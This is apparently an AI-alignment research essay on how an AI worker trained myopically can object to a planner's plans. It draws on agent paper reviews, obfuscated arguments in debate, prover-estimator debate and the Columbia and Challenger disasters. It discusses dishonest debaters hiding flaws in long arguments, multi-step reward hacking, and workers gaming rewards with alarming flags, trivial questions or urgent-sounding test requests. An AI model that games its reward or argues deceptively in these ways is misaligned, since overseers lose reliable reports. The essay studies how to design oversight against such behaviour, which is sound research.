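In one case, a paper gave 571 millielectronvolts for the splitting between two energy levels in tungsten disulphide, and the agent got 429. The agent's result for a related material agreed with the paper's to within 2%, and experiments on tungsten disulphide give 400 to 410. A reader could hardly have noticed this error, because 571 isn't obviously wrong. One of the three concerns found by reading involved an absurd figure, a binding energy at least a thousand times too large.

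The count of 85 probably overstates how much depended on the calculations. Huang also had AI judges reclassify the concerns without seeing the first classification, and they classified only 63 of the 88 (71.6%) as arising after a calculation. In all 22 disputed cases, the judges thought the agent had already written down the substance of its concern while reading and that the calculation had only put a number on it. The papers had also passed peer review, which tends to remove errors that a reader can find.

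No one had asked these agents to look for errors as they read, either. Huang did ask for this in a separate test on one paper about very small transistors. The agent named 14 concerns when told to list them before using any tool. When it read about its tools first, it named only 5, mostly ones the tools could easily test.

One of the 14 objections was that the paper set the resistance of the transistor's contacts to zero without justifying this. Later calculations showed that the paper's main claim about its smallest transistor fails if the contact resistance exceeds 31 ohm-micrometres, about a quarter of the lowest value that experimenters had reached with such materials. None of the 21 concerns in the published peer review is about contact resistance.

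The agent also suspected that correcting the material's band gap, a basic electronic property, would make the transistor switch off more sharply. The correction raised the gap by 69%, but the transistor switched off slightly less sharply. Both suspicions had sounded reasonable, and the agent needed the calculations to find out which was right.

A worker whose episode ends before it can calculate anything would have the suspicions but no checkable claims to support them. Under the required format it should report neither, so the planner would lose the good suspicion along with the bad one. Longer episodes help, but they weaken the case for myopic training. The review of the transistor paper took just over two hours and 239 tool calls, and it relied on software that a person and an agent had spent about a week getting to run. A single reward for all 239 actions would bring back the incentive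 for multi-step reward hacking that MONA removes. If each action gets its own approval, an overseer has to decide whether a calculation is worth starting before anyone knows the result.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

A worker may also know that a plan is wrong without knowing where. Barnes and Christiano found this problem in experiments where people debated physics questions in front of a human judge. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that was invalid because of a few flawed steps, without either debater knowing which steps were flawed. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater can answer only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and when the judge checks a step, it is almost always correct.

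Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, so it has smaller prime factors. A debater who wants to deny this can choose a number X and argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these statements is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. The security of RSA encryption depends on that being infeasible.

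The objection form can handle this example, because a worker may quote the conclusion instead of a step, and the grader can run the primality test. Barnes and Christiano don't expect the example to cause real trouble either, because a judge could probably see that one argument is much easier to check than the other. The difficulty arises when nobody can quickly test the conclusion. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying.

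Suppose the planner justifies a new server with a 60-line estimate of its capacity, and one line is wrong. The worker is confident from experience that the server will be too slow. A grader that checks three lines at random has a 5% chance of finding the error. The planner may have made the error honestly, since even mathematicians have sometimes believed an incorrect proof for years.

The grader can't trust the worker, because a worker attacking a sound estimate could also insist there must be an error somewhere. In both cases the grader would see a long argument in which every line it checks is correct. If the grader upheld such objections, a worker could win credit by objecting to any long plan.

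### Doubting a plan without finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a kind of debate in which the critic doesn't have to locate the flaw. It has four steps:

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and splits her argument for it into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how probable he thinks the subclaims are.
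3. Alice chooses one subclaim and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice earns more the further off Bob's probability is, but only if she is right about the direction of his error. Suppose ten subclaims support the capacity estimate, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, he is off by at most one point. So she gains very little, even though Bob never found the error.

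A worker would play Bob's role and the planner Alice's. When the two debaters review code, for instance, Bob can guess from a program's structure where bugs are likely, without having to point to a faulty line, and Alice has to supply enough tests to answer his doubts.

The protocol protects sound arguments only under two assumptions. The first is provability, which means that Alice can answer every subclaim in her argument correctly. The second is stability, which means that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may come out wrong with probability at most

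ρ·ε

where ρ measures how delicate the argument is. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. Overturning that majority would take fatal flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. In a chain of ten steps that must all be correct, one error in a random step ruins the conclusion every time, although each step is wrong only one time in ten. Here ρ is 10.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. For a depth of two, this guarantee falls from 1/64 when ρ is 4 to 1/1,000 when ρ is 10, so training gets a much weaker reward signal when the argument is less stable. If an argument isn't stable enough, the protocol rejects it even if it is correct. An honest Bob doesn't need stability to win on average against a wrong argument, and he can do so with computing effort comparable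 to Alice's.

This errs on the side of safety, but it could be a serious drawback for a planner, because many correct plans depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might give machine-checked proofs for the exact parts of an argument and use the protocol for the rest. That could help more with a proof than with a migration.

The protocol also doesn't transfer directly to a worker. Its guarantee assumes that developers train two AIs against each other, and a human planner isn't in training. Bob's reward depends on how Alice answers him, and a myopic scheme has to exclude that dependence.

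The paper's last three authors found an error in the original main theorem's definition of stability and corrected it in the July 2026 version. Barnes had commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the post that announced the protocol. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

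The first attempt to train models in this way was discouraging. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, debate answers to reading comprehension questions. They trained the estimator directly on the accuracy of its probabilities, but with the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy hovered around 60% and the prover hardly changed. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 50%.

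Guan and Hou don't consider this a refutation of the theory. They blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what this kind of training can teach, but their models may have been too weak to split an argument sensibly. They also kept the debates short and did not test whether a prover could hide a flaw, which is the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

### Having to prove that a situation is unsafe

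A demand for proof can also stop people from getting the evidence they need. In January 2003, film of the launch of the space shuttle Columbia showed a piece of insulating foam hitting the left wing, the largest such strike anyone had seen. Engineers could not tell from the film how badly the wing was damaged, and their tool for estimating damage had never been validated for an object nearly that large. They asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers asked them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" without telling them how. Nobody took the pictures, and on 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people aboard.

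The board that investigated the accident concluded that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when normally someone has to prove it is safe. It added that only the pictures they had requested could have helped them prove it. The pictures might have mattered, because a later study found that a rescue by another shuttle would have been challenging but feasible if managers had known about the damage within the first week.

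The board saw the same reversal before the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, recommended delaying the launch because of the cold. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had no figures for the danger but knew that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". Both groups of engineers had an alternative, since one wanted pictures and the other wanted a limit on launch temperature, but neither could supply the witness. They could show that the strike and the cold were outside all earlier experience, but the managers did not accept this as enough.

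An AI worker can be in the same position when someone else controls the evidence. A worker without access to the live database can't run the test that would prove its point, just as the engineers couldn't order a photograph. If the planner refuses the test because the worker hasn't proved a flaw, the worker has no way to prove one.

The comparison with Columbia is weaker on why people kept quiet. Some Columbia engineers feared ridicule, and their doubts dropped out of the message as it passed up a hierarchy. An AI worker has no reputation to protect and can write to the planner directly, although a heavy penalty for rejected objections might silence it just as effectively. NASA's managers also decided both whether the evidence was good enough and whether to act. Under the proposal, a failed check lowers the worker's reward, but the planner can still read the objection and order a test.

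The board investigated Columbia because it ended in disaster, so the case can't show how often such worries are groundless. The board also did not want engineers to be less rigorous. It thought they should have given managers a quantified range of uncertainty. It criticised their main slide because the headings and layout emphasised what the managers already believed.

### Reporting what the worker cannot prove

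A developer can add other ways to object alongside the form. The table assesses five of them.

| Remedy | Does training stay myopic? | Does it reopen the reward for rhetoric? |
|---|---|---|
| A flag that earns and costs nothing | Yes | No |
| A question in place of a claim | Yes, if the reward ignores the planner's answer | Only if someone's opinion of the question affects the reward |
| A request for more time or a test | Yes, if the test examines what already exists | Yes, if the worker has to persuade someone to run the test |
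| A claim that a justification is missing | Yes | Slightly, when someone has to judge what needed justifying |
| A forecast scored later | Only on finished projects | No |

To raise a flag, the worker would tick a box and add one sentence, such as "This script resembles ones that lose data." The flag never changes the reward, so training doesn't favour alarming flags over plain ones. Training also doesn't teach the worker when to flag, so the worker might flag everything or nothing. If the developer deducts reward for missing planted flaws, a flag shouldn't count as finding one, because the worker would then flag every subgoal to avoid the deduction.

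The developer can still check whether the flags predict faults. If 10% of flagged subgoals later turn out to be faulty, compared with 2% of the others, the planner should read the flags. Flags also suit disagreements about values, because the planner can consider the worker's view without a grader having to rule on it.

A worker that isn't sure can ask a question. The planner can answer "Has anyone restored this backup?" in a few seconds, so even a bad question wastes little time. An unrewarded question works much like a flag. A developer who wants to reward good questions could have the grader check that the project's files don't already contain the answer. The worker could then earn credit by asking endless trivial questions, so it should get only one per subgoal. A question can also contain a claim that nobody checks, as in "Do you realise that billing will collapse?"

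A request for a test would have suited the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia and the agent that doubted the contact resistance. The request should name the test, what it would take to run, and the result that would confirm the worry. A worker might write, "Restore last night's backup on a spare machine, which takes three hours. If any rows are missing, don't drop the column." The grader can immediately check whether the test is possible and whether it bears on a condition the planner stated.

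The developer could also reward the worker if the test finds a fault. This is compatible with myopic training as long as the test examines things as they were when the worker asked, though the episode would have to stay open for three hours. A bigger problem is that if the planner chooses which tests to run, the worker gains by making its requests sound urgent. During training, the developer could instead run a random sample of the requested tests, regardless of their wording. The developer should not reward extra time in itself, or the worker will learn to ask for more of it.

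Sometimes the worker can turn a doubt about the world into a checkable claim about the plan. If it can't show that the backup is unreadable, it can still show that the planner has given no evidence that anyone tested it. Huang's agents found one such omission just by reading a paper, which had left out the atomic positions needed to repeat its calculations.

Like other obscurity claims, this kind of objection applies to almost any plan. The developer can limit it by listing in advance the steps that need evidence, such as deleting data or changing payments. For those steps, the planner has to show that the action is safe, so the worker doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous. Checking whether the evidence is there takes little judgement, so the worker's tone has little effect on the grade. For a step that isn't on the list, the worker would have to argue that the planner should have justified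 it, and a persuasive tone could sway the grader.

The 5% chance that nobody can restore the backup could be stated as a forecast, but the developer has to score forecasts carefully. Barnes and Christiano give the example of an event whose true probability is 98%. If one debater states 98%, another states 99.99%, and the judge prefers whichever was closer to the outcome, the debater who exaggerates wins 98% of the time. They therefore use a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. One such rule sets the score to the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The expected score is then −0.098 for stating 98% and −0.184 for stating 99.99%, so exaggerating lowers it.

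A forecast is only a number, so it can't contain rhetoric. But scoring it by how the current project turns out would make the reward outcome-based. A worker that predicted trouble would gain if trouble came, but would lose reward if the planner heeded the warning and repaired the backup, even though its forecast was useful.

The developer can avoid both problems by training on finished projects. The worker sees an old subgoal, states how likely it was to fail, and is scored against the records, which nothing it writes can change. On current projects, the developer can still collect forecasts and show the planner how accurate the worker's earlier ones were, as long as this doesn't affect the reward. But checking forecasts of small risks requires a large archive. Among 100 subgoals with a 5% risk of failure, five will fail on average, but two or eight failures would be unremarkable, so a developer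 would need many hundreds of such subgoals to tell whether a worker that forecast 5% should have forecast 2%.
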